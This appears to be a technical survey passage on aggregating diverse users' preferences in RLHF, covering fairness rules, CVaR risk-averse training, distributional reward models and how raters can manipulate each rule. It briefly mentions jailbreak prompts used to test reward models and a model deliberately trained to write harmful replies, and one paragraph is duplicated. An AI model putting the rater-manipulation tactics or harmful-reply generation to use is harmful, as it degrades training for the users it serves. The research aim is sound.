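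The reward formula resembles Park and colleagues' rule, but its exponents are positive, so it slightly favours replies that serve groups unequally. If two groups have equal weights, a reply with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.355, while one with 0.7 for both scores 0.350. Priority for the worse served comes entirely from the weights $w_g$. Applying Park and colleagues' rule to the groups' running averages with $\alpha = -10$ would produce the same weights. A single fixed $\alpha$ can therefore favour groups in this way. Srewa and colleagues state that none can, but that is true only when the rule applies to each reply separately.

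They tested APPA on two sets of survey questions. One has 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys, with each country as a group, and the other covers demographic groups in the United States. The model read a question and estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer, without being told which group to consider. Each group's reward measured how closely this estimate matched that group's answers. The table shows scores on held-out questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell gives the average across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

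| Survey and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| International, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| United States, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| United States, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |

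In a second task, the model ranked the answers. On the international survey, APPA had the best average score and the best score for the worst group with all three models. Its largest gain was with Gemma, where the worst group scored 0.461, compared with 0.359 after training on the average, an increase of 28%.

Training on the minimum did better than APPA in three cases, all on the US survey. For Qwen's percentage estimates, its average was 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA. In the ranking task, its worst-group score was higher for Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and for Qwen (0.237 against 0.230), although APPA had the higher average for both models.

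Training on the minimum often produced a lower minimum than APPA did. A likely reason is that training and testing applied the minimum at different points. Training took the lowest group reward for each reply, while the test averaged each group's rewards over all questions and then took the lowest average. In our example without B, training on the minimum would always select C, which gives both groups an average of 5. Answering half the questions with A and the other half with D would raise both averages to 5.5. Srewa and colleagues add that training on the minimum discards every other group's reward, which can stall learning.

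It is harder to explain why APPA also had a higher average than training on the average itself. Better fairness cannot account for this, because no policy can have a higher average than one that fully maximizes it. The methods probably differed in how well training worked. Training on the international average left Qwen slightly below its starting score of 0.730, which supports this explanation. Chance may also have contributed, since Srewa and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

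A separate model, PluralLLM, predicted every group's survey answers for both training and testing, because many countries had answered only some of the questions. If its predictions for a small group are wrong, APPA learns to match them and scores well on the test for doing so. The experiments show that APPA can balance several predicted targets, but not that people in the worst-served group would be more satisfied with an assistant's replies.

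*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method with one Gemma model and only the international survey. That version switched to a plain average once the fairness index reached 0.9. On one of the main measures, the index was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive weights probably had little or no effect. The adaptive, average and minimum rules all finished with the same scores on that measure, to two decimal places. APPA's higher threshold keeps the weights active longer.

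### Choosing epsilon

Before training, a developer can put Atkinson's leaky-bucket question to people in terms of satisfaction. Suppose one user's satisfaction is 8 and another's is 4. If a respondent would let the first lose up to $k$ small steps so that the second could gain one, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log k}{\log(8/4)}$$

An answer of 4, for example, implies an $\varepsilon$ of 2. A second question, about users at 10 and 5, can test whether a power mean is the right kind of rule. Under a power mean, someone who answered 4 should answer 4 again, because the ratio is the same. Under Park and colleagues' rule, the wider gap would raise the answer to about 5.7. If people's answers fit neither pattern, no single parameter describes their views.

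Abstract questions are hard to answer, so the developer should also train a small set of policies, such as ones with $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, plus maximin. The developer can then compare the groups' satisfaction under each policy on new prompts and show people some of the replies that differ between policies. Some disagreements about $\varepsilon$ may not matter. For example, when the assistant could mix A, B and C without a KL penalty, every value from 1 to about 3.6 led to the same policy.

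In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a portfolio can cover settings between those the developer trained. They trained models with six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to match models trained directly at five other weightings. Using the nearest model and merging the parameters of the two nearest models both helped, but neither consistently matched direct training. A portfolio is therefore useful for narrowing the range of weightings, after which the developer should train the chosen policy directly.

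They also looked for a way to predict conflict before training. In data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies in only 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different replies in 77% of pairs, and no weight improved both in the main experiment. A developer could measure how often two groups prefer different replies, since a portfolio is of little use if the groups rarely disagree. But the prediction failed on data with ratings from GPT-4, where long and repetitive replies distorted the scores.

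The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects whether an assistant should ask a clarifying question before it answers, a problem that Charlotte Park, Donahue and Raghavan study in *When to Ask a Question*. Suppose answering this question lowers every user's satisfaction by the same amount but reveals the user's group. The assistant can then give A to the majority and C to the minority.

| Rule | Best reply without asking | Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile |
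|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | 0.6 points |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 1$ or 2 | B | 1 point |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 10$ | C | 0.8 points |
| Maximin | C | 0 points |

Moderate priority gives more weight than the mean rule does to what the minority gains from a better reply, so it makes asking more attractive. Under maximin, asking is never worthwhile in this example, because minority users already get C, their favourite of the three replies, and a question would only take up their time.

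## Risk-averse training: avoiding bad replies is not the same as protecting badly served people

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that even a one-in-a-million failure matters when people send an assistant billions of questions. Ordinary RLHF does little to remove such failures, because they barely change the average reward. Risk-averse training concentrates on the assistant's worst replies instead. It uses much the same mathematics as the rules that favour the worst-served users, but an assistant can score well on its measures while always failing the same minority of users.

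### Learning from the worst replies

The usual measure is CVaR, applied to replies instead of people. If $Z$ is the reward of a randomly drawn reply, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$ is the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of replies. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that avoids sorting the replies:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

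Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and only replies with rewards below it add to the average shortfall. Suppose an assistant's replies have rewards of 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, all equally likely, and $\alpha = 0.4$. The worst two rewards average 4. A threshold of 6 has an average shortfall of 0.8, which gives the same result, $6 - 0.8/0.4 = 4$, while thresholds of 5 and 8 both give 3.5. Raising the reward of 2 to 3 would add 0.5 to the result of 4, but raising the 9 to 10 would not change it.

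Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, built this idea into RLHF. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the completions, and PPO updates the model. A model trained only on its worst completions may never learn to write good ones, so the updates use the whole batch at first and gradually drop the higher-scoring completions until only the lowest-scoring ones remain. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and batches of 100, the number used in each update would fall from 100 to 40.

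The models had to finish film reviews positively or continue other texts without toxic language. The table gives classifier scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
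| Other toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity scores varied little across three training runs. GPT-2's film review scores varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J scores come from a single run. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

Because this method ranks the whole batch together, answers to difficult prompts can fill the tail. Suppose half the completions answer a hard prompt and score between 2 and 4. The other half answer an easy prompt, and most of these score 8 but a tenth score 5. The worst fifth of the batch then contains only answers to the hard prompt, so the avoidable 5s don't affect training. Liu, Wu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt, so the easy prompt's tail includes the 5s.

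Another difficulty is that bad replies become rarer as training succeeds. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the developer would generate 100 replies to learn from one. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to write low-reward replies that the assistant could plausibly give, then make the assistant less likely to give them. In a small test with two-token continuations of one sentence, ordinary training soon made little further progress in reducing offensive words, while their method kept reducing them at almost the same average reward. With models of up to a billion parameters, it achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad replies, with half as many updates to the assistant. However, the second model is harmful by design, and someone could steal or misuse it.

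### Adjusting the level of caution

Liu, Wu and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$ for medical or legal advice and a larger one for creative writing, where too much caution can make replies less helpful or varied. They train a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can change $\alpha$ without retraining.

A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. Training raises the prediction if less than a fraction $\alpha$ of replies fall below it, and lowers it if more do. The assistant's update gives all replies above the threshold the same credit, and gives replies below it less credit the further below they are.

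The researchers compared this model with versions of Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each trained at a fixed risk level. The main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters, and automatic classifiers supplied the scores.

| Training | Safety score, worst 20% of replies | Safety score, worst 80% | Film review score, worst 20% | Film review score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
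| Fixed, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Fixed, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, strongly cautious training did not visibly hurt performance. The model trained on the worst 10% of replies did best of the three fixed models, even when the score covered 80% of replies. On film reviews, cautious training may have lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79, but results varied too much between runs to be sure.

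### Limiting harm across the whole distribution

A developer can also maximize average helpfulness while limiting harm. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, does this by scoring helpfulness and harm with separate models and keeping average harm below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe replies can make up for a few very harmful ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of harm scores with that of the reference policy. They put each policy's scores in order and match them by rank, comparing median with median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. If the new policy's score is no higher at any rank, the reference policy's harm has "first-order stochastic dominance" over the new policy's, which means that the new policy is at least as safe throughout. Their training constraint is

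$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $Q(q)$ is the harm score at rank $q$, $\kappa$ is the required improvement, and the weights $w(q)$ determine which ranks matter most. Putting all the weight on the most harmful ranks targets the CVaR of harm.

The constraint counts improvements but ignores any worsening. Suppose every reply from the reference policy has a harm score of 0, while 90% of the new policy's replies score −20 and 10% score 30. With equal weights, the left side is 18, well above the 10 that the researchers required, even though the worst replies have become much more harmful. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reveal this. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee an improvement of $\kappa$ only if no rank gets worse, and they expect any such worsening to shrink as training proceeds.

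The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of seven sets of weights. The harm model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version and between 88% and 96% for the others. The CVaR version's most harmful replies were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average harm score was higher and its helpfulness score from the reward model was lower. Three other versions had 96% of their replies classified as safe and roughly matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest.

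### Whether robustness costs average performance

Zhao and colleagues observe that methods for reducing bad replies usually lower average performance. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) claim "robustness without a performance tax" for a risk-averse form of Nash learning. Their version scores a reply by its chances against an opponent's replies, giving more weight to those it does badly against instead of taking a plain average. It does this using CVaR or a smoother formula called entropic risk.

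In Horwitz and colleagues' safety experiments, a reply won only if a language model judge preferred it and a harm model rated it safer. On the hardest eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-averse setting won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the corresponding ordinary method. On prompts linked to severe harm, the figures were 60.9% and 57.2%. But each set had only 100 prompts, so the hardest eighth contained about 12, and the reported uncertainty on the first comparison was around 10 points. On the hardest quarter of prompts, the five risk-averse settings improved on the ordinary method by 0.2 to 5.0 points, averaged over four sets of prompts. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in how often the judge preferred the replies, but a test of this size could miss a small fall.

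Robustness can come with almost no loss in the average if several policies have almost the same average, or if ordinary training stops short of the policy with the best average, as it may have done in the APPA experiments. Stopping short may also explain the safety scores reported by Liu, Wu and colleagues.

Horwitz and colleagues also tested two variants based on group DRO, which did slightly worse than their main methods. They used levels of harm severity as the groups and did not test using raters instead, though their formulas allow it.

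### How a minority disappears from the tail

In these experiments, automatic judges scored each reply on behalf of all users. Suppose the pooled reward in our 100-user example equals average satisfaction. An assistant that always gives reply A then gets a reward of 7.6 every time. Its worst 20% of replies average 7.6, as do its worst 1%. CVaR over replies therefore ranks A above B (7.2) and C (5) at every risk level.

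A second assistant gives everyone a reply worth 9 four times out of five, and a reply worth 2 the rest of the time. It has the same mean of 7.6, but CVaR depends on what the developer counts as a case:

| Worst 20% of | Always gives A | Occasionally fails everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, scored by their pooled reward | 7.6 | 2 |
| Pairs of a reply and a person | 2 | 2 |
| People, scored by their average over many replies | 2 | 7.6 |

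Looking at pairs makes the minority visible, but does not distinguish users who are always badly served from those who are occasionally unlucky. To find the users who are always badly served, the developer must first average each person's satisfaction and then take the lowest averages, as in the CVaR over people described earlier.

Transforming rewards can also fail to protect the minority. A concave transformation applies the priority-weighting curve to rewards, so it gives priority to poor replies. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2024) subtracts a baseline from the reward and takes $\log \sigma$ of the difference. Raising a reply from 2 points below the baseline to 1 below then counts about ten times as much as raising it from 2 above to 3 above. With a baseline of 5, applying this transformation to the pooled reward still ranks A first,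 because it cannot change the order of individual replies. Transforming each user's score before averaging puts B first with −0.30, ahead of A with −0.62 and C with −0.69.

Caution about an opponent's replies does not help the minority either. If users always pick their favourite, A wins 80% of votes against B or C and 50% against itself, while B wins 20% against A, 50% against itself and 80% against C. Against every opponent, A does at least as well as B and better than C, so Horwitz and colleagues' method would still favour A. A rule that measured win rates separately for the majority and minority, then chose the reply whose lower win rate was highest, would select B. Against an even mix of the three replies, A wins 83% of the majority's votes but 17% of the minority's, while B wins 50% in both groups.

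### Estimating how much judgments vary

A developer who does not know who gave each judgment may still be able to estimate how divided opinion is about a reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for this, distributional preference learning, in the same paper as their proof about win rates. The reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

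$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version estimates the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposing camps. The spread describes variation in judgments, so it does not vanish as the developer collects more data.

The developer can then rank replies by a low quantile, such as the score that 99% of judgments would exceed. If the judgments follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this score is $\mu - 2.33s$. A disputed reply with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −1.7, so it ranks below a less disputed reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gets 0.8.

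Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained the reward models on both halves together, without labels showing which criterion the raters had used, so replies that were helpful but harmful received conflicting judgments. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, to measure how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

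| Reward model | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version nearly halved the ordinary model's error rate but was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came from using the low quantile, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when their means were used for ranking instead. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not use them to train an assistant. The conflict was also between two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than between groups of people.

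*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets of human judgments and found that when people disagree, their judgments often form clusters or opposing poles instead of varying slightly around a mean. The model's estimated scores also split into separate peaks more often for replies that divided people more. A single bell curve cannot represent this pattern. For reply A, it would centre on 7.6, a score that no user gives.

 

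The model's estimated scores also split into separate peaks more often for replies that divided people more strongly. A single bell curve cannot represent separate peaks. For reply A, it would centre on 7.6, a score that no user gives.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes disagreement into account without retraining the assistant. The method collects or estimates several people's judgments of each candidate reply, then selects a reply by entropic risk. Applied to raters' scores, entropic risk has the same form as Park and colleagues' logarithmic rule, so the same calculation covers both caution about disagreement and priority for dissatisfied raters. In tests, the method reduced disagreement and tail risk while average quality remained competitive.

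Comparisons alone may not reveal which reply divides opinion. In the example with 100 users, the users split 80 to 20 on every pair of replies. A bell-curve model can match these votes almost exactly by giving either A or C a wide spread and the other two replies narrow ones. When the replies are ranked by their 1% quantile, A can come last if it has the wide spread and first if C does.

Replies that all users rate the same would help to settle the matter. If the data included replies that everyone rates at 1, 3 and 8, A would always beat the first but would beat the other two only 80% of the time, so a fifth of users must rate A between 1 and 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method worked in a simulation with this advantage, where raters agreed about most options and disagreed only about those in the top fifth of the range. But even an accurate spread of ratings for each reply does not show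 whether the same people are dissatisfied every time.

### Matching the method to the harm

CVaR over replies suits rare, severe failures that almost everyone would recognize, such as instructions for a dangerous dose of a medicine. Pooled scores are adequate here because raters broadly agree, and the developer does not need to know who the raters are.

Some replies are dangerous only to certain people. Advice to fast for two days may be harmless to most users but risky for someone with diabetes. The developer therefore needs to consider pairs of replies and people, using judgments from those at risk or from experts who understand the risk. A small tail of the worst pairs is estimated from few judgments, so errors or dishonest ratings can easily distort it.

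To detect persistent poor service, a developer needs records that link judgments to the same person or group across many prompts. The developer can then average satisfaction for each person or group and apply maximin, priority weighting or CVaR to those averages.

A developer can combine a limit on severe harm with a welfare rule for everything else, but the two may conflict. If the harm model gives a high score to any discussion of illegal drugs, a strict limit will make the assistant refuse questions about them. This would affect most users little, but people who use drugs would lose safety information they need. The developer should therefore compare each group's satisfaction before and after tightening the limit.

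## How raters can exploit each rule

Every rule so far treats raters' reported judgments as honest, but a rater who knows how the developer will combine them may get a better result by lying. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Maximin, CVaR and priority weighting are especially vulnerable to exploitation because they give the most influence to people who report the lowest satisfaction. Discarding extreme values, the usual protection against bad data, may also remove feedback from the badly served users these rules are meant to help.

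### What one rater in a hundred can do

Suppose 1% of raters form a bloc and can give any reply any score from 0 to 10. The table shows the most the bloc can change a reply's overall score by changing its own scores.

| Rule | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean ($\varepsilon = 1$), lowest permitted score 1 | 0.2 |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 2$, lowest permitted score 1 | 0.8 |
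| Power mean, $\varepsilon \ge 1$, zeros permitted | 10 |
| Maximin over individuals | 10 |

CVaR over the worst fifth averages only those raters' scores, so each of them counts five times as much as under the mean. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 or more, a single zero makes the power mean zero, which lets any rater veto a reply. Raising the lowest permitted score to 1 removes the veto, but a reply that is worthless to some users then counts as worth 1 to them.

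If the developer applies maximin to groups, a bloc must first get the developer to recognise it as a group. It can then score its favourite reply at 1 and everything else at 0. As long as every other group rates all the replies at 2 or more, the bloc appears worst served whatever the assistant does, so training gives all the weight to the bloc's scores. Raters have less room for this lie if they compare replies instead of scoring them, because comparisons do not show how satisfied a rater is overall.

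### Exaggeration in the example with 100 users

The next table shows how few of the 100 users have to exaggerate to change the selected reply, if everyone else is honest.

| Rule | Honest result | Users who exaggerate | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | 6 of the minority | B |
| CVaR, worst fifth | C | 5 of the majority | B |
| Maximin over group averages | C | 17 of the majority | B |
| Maximin over individuals | C | 1 of the majority | A |
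| Geometric mean, zeros permitted | B | 1 of either group | That group's favourite |

Under the mean, A's total is 40 points higher than B's. Each minority user who scores A at 0 and B at 10 narrows the gap by 8 points, so six such users are enough for B to win. But even if the whole minority lies, it cannot make C win, because the majority's honest scores alone give A a mean of 7.2, and C's mean can reach 6 at most.

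With the geometric mean, the minority can change the winner from B to C without using a zero, by scoring B below about 0.76 and A below about 0.48. If the lowest permitted score is 1, the same tactic backfires. When the minority scores A, B and C at 1, 1 and 10, their geometric means are 5.80, 5.28 and 5.74, so A, the minority's least favourite, wins. The majority can make A win with a much smaller lie, by raising its score for A from 9 to 10.

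Well-served users can therefore exploit these rules by pretending to be badly served. In three of the five rows, the majority gains by exaggerating.

### The price of a strategyproof method

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that raters can manipulate existing methods. In their model, a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. Each rater has their own weights but may answer as if they had different ones.

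Their counterexample for MaxMin-RLHF needs only two raters. Reply A is worth 0.5 to each rater, and reply B is worth 0.75 to the first rater and 0.375 to the second. Maximin selects A if both raters are honest. If the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing, A's minimum falls to 0 and maximin selects B.

They also examined the cautious method of Zhong and colleagues, in a version that maximizes total reward instead of Nash welfare. In their example, one rater slightly prefers a reply that is worthless to everyone else. This rater gets the reply selected by claiming to care intensely about a feature of it that nobody values, and the group loses almost all of its satisfaction. The case is extreme, because everyone else's preferences are so weak that one rater who claims the maximum strength can match them all. Still, it shows that even unlimited data from honest raters does not prevent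 this kind of manipulation.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction. Their proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule that involves no chance and can select any of three or more options must always choose the same voter's favorite option.

Choosing that voter at random does not solve the problem. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite, which they value at 10. They all value the same second choice at 9.9 and every other reply at 0. Whichever rater is chosen, their favourite has a mean value of 0.1 across all the raters, while the shared second choice has a mean of 9.9.

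Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's feature weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's answers alone. It then takes the median weight for each feature and selects the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. A rater's possible gain from lying is at most proportional to

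$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic terms. Here $n$ is the number of answers per rater, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is larger when the rater's comparisons poorly cover the policies that training might produce.

The guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making replies longer without making them more detailed. Raters then in effect vote on each feature separately. If the estimates are accurate, the policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction most raters prefer, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. But the minority is outvoted however much it cares about the feature.

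According to a second theorem, average satisfaction approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and answers grow. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens when preferences are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 20% of students value information about Pell Grants at 10 and the other 80% value it at −1. The average is 1.2, but the median is −1 however many students take part, so the method would leave the information out.

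### When pooled training resists manipulation

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule as raters become more decisive, which seems to conflict with these results.

The paper assumes that raters compare the same pairs of replies in training that the assistant later chooses between, and that the assistant picks each reply with the probability that the fitted model predicts. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same effect on people's average welfare as copying a randomly selected rater for each choice. If a rater's honest answer is always the reply they prefer, a false answer can only make the assistant more likely to give a reply they like less.

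When answers are noisy, raters can gain by hiding their hesitation. A rater who prefers a reply by 1 point and answers honestly would pick it 73% of the time, but picking it every time gives that preference more influence. Raters with strong preferences already answer almost consistently, so they have little room to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues study manipulation that includes this kind of exaggeration.

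The two results also differ in what happens after the reward model is fitted. With a weak KL penalty, ordinary RLHF almost always gives the highest-scoring reply instead of reproducing the vote shares, so even decisive raters can gain by falsely ranking a rival reply low. In an earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three replies X, Y, Z and the other 40% ranked them Y, Z, X. Y came first, with a win rate of 70% to X's 60%. If just over a third of the larger group falsely prefer Z to Y, Y's win rate falls below 60% and X comes first. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also list manipulation of Borda-like training as an unsolved problem.

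Copying a random rater is strategyproof but does little for a minority. In the example with 100 users, it produces A 80% of the time and C 20%, which gives the minority an average of 2.6. The paper proves that the loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely and many others weakly disagree. The loss was limited in the paper's four datasets of real choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and replies from language models. But in the data on model replies, this rule, ordinary training and the mean rule all left some people worse off than random choices would have.

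### False members and invented groups

Raters can have much more influence by falsely claiming to belong to a small group than by exaggerating their scores as members of a large one. Suppose the developer applies maximin to the average scores of the majority and minority, and some majority users want A to be selected. This would take 61 of them exaggerating their scores as majority users, but only seven if they register as minority users. By scoring A at 10 and the other replies at 0, those seven raise the minority's apparent average for A to 4.1 and lower its averages for B and C to 3.0 and 3.7. Maximin then selects A, even though real minority users like it least.

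A developer who groups raters by clustering their answers does not need to rely on what they say about themselves, but a bloc can create a false cluster by agreeing on an unusual pattern of answers. If the developer uses only two or three clusters, a bloc of 1% may be too small to get its own. Using more clusters makes small groups easier to find, whether they are real or invented. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) warns that colluding participants could defeat its defence, and that corrupted data is hard to tell apart from data that is merely different.

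Federated methods such as APPA rely on the rewards that groups report, so a group can also increase its weight by understating its rewards. Suppose two groups both have a true average reward of 0.8. If one understates its rewards until its running average falls to 0.5, APPA's formula gives that group 95% of the weight.

### Corrupted feedback

Careless or malicious answers can do similar damage even if nobody is trying to obtain a particular reply. Ni and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that CVaR can give a bad case up to $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an error in that case's reward can matter 100 times as much as it would under the mean.

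They study a system that learns from one comparison per round while an attacker reverses up to $C$ answers in $K$ rounds. Apart from smaller terms, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

where $\kappa$ now measures how strongly raters' choices respond to differences in reward. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second, which comes from the attack, by 10.

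To limit the damage, Ni and Lai give less weight to comparisons that involve features the system knows little about, because false answers have the most influence there. This reduced losses in simulations of four attacks. But a system may know little about a feature because the feature matters mainly to a small group, so the defence could slow learning about that group's needs.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how fragile training on the worst cases can be. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and the method of Hashimoto and colleagues on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. Both performed well after the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen because models fitted them poorly.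 Reversing 20% of the remaining labels then hardly affected ordinary training but made the other two methods much worse.

Their remedy discards the examples with the highest losses in each batch before applying the tail measure to the rest. In their experiments, this improved both accuracy and stability. The developer has to guess how much of the data is bad, and a high guess can remove the minority. We can see this by discarding the lowest scores for each reply in the example with 100 users, then applying CVaR to the worst fifth of those that remain:

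| Scores discarded | A | B | C | Selected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |
| Lowest 5% | 3.47 | 4.84 | 5.00 | C |
| Lowest 10% | 5.11 | 5.78 | 5.00 | B |
| Lowest 20% | 9.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 | A |

Discarding 5% would prevent the five majority users from changing the result from C to B, as they did in the earlier table, but discarding 20% would remove every honest minority score for A and B.

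Research on federated learning has repeatedly met the same problem. *FedPCA* (2025) found that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have high losses, so giving high-loss participants more weight amplifies errors, while giving them less neglects the rare data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes evidence that standard defences can exclude honest participants from minority groups. These defences may also miss a careful attacker. *Fairis* (2026) notes that medians and trimmed averages target outliers, while attacks on fairness can use updates of ordinary size that barely change overall accuracy.

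*Ditto* (2020) eases the conflict by giving each participant a personalized model, but this does not help a developer who needs one default reply. *FUSE* (2026) keeps a single model and gives more weight to participants with high losses, while rejecting suspicious updates up to a limit. The developer still has to choose that limit in advance, and it serves the same purpose as the percentage in the table above.

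### Defences and what they cost the minority

**Caps on weight.** A developer can limit each person's weight to a fixed multiple of an equal share. If the worst served get as much weight as the cap allows, the result is CVaR, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 divided by the multiple. A cap of 2 is therefore CVaR over the worst half, which selects B in the example and lets a bloc of 1% change a score by at most 0.2. The cap works even if the developer cannot identify which raters are lying. However, it also limits how much the rule can protect very small minorities. With a cap of 2, a group of 1% can never have more than 2% of the weight, however badly the assistant serves it.

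Checking raters' group membership and fixing the number of raters from each group in advance would stop the seven impostors, but not real members who exaggerate. The checks would also exclude people who cannot prove their membership or would be at risk if they disclosed it.

**Medians within groups.** The median across all 100 users selects A whatever the minority reports, so it can't protect them. Applying maximin to each group's median protects them much better. It selects C when everyone is honest, and 20 impostors would have to join the minority to change that, compared with seven if the developer uses averages. However, it ignores badly served people who make up less than half of their own group, and it can fail once a group has as many liars as honest members. In an experiment in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026),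 three of five participants were unreliable, and an existing median-based method gave those three 93% of the weight.

**Quality checks.** *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users replies from a stronger and a weaker model, then gives more weight to those who prefer the stronger model's replies. This can filter out careless answers, but it may also penalize users whom the supposedly stronger model serves badly.

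Park and colleagues designed a scheme of charges that makes honesty the raters' best strategy. It assumes that raters' satisfaction with the result can be measured in the same units as the charges. Many such schemes extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on others.

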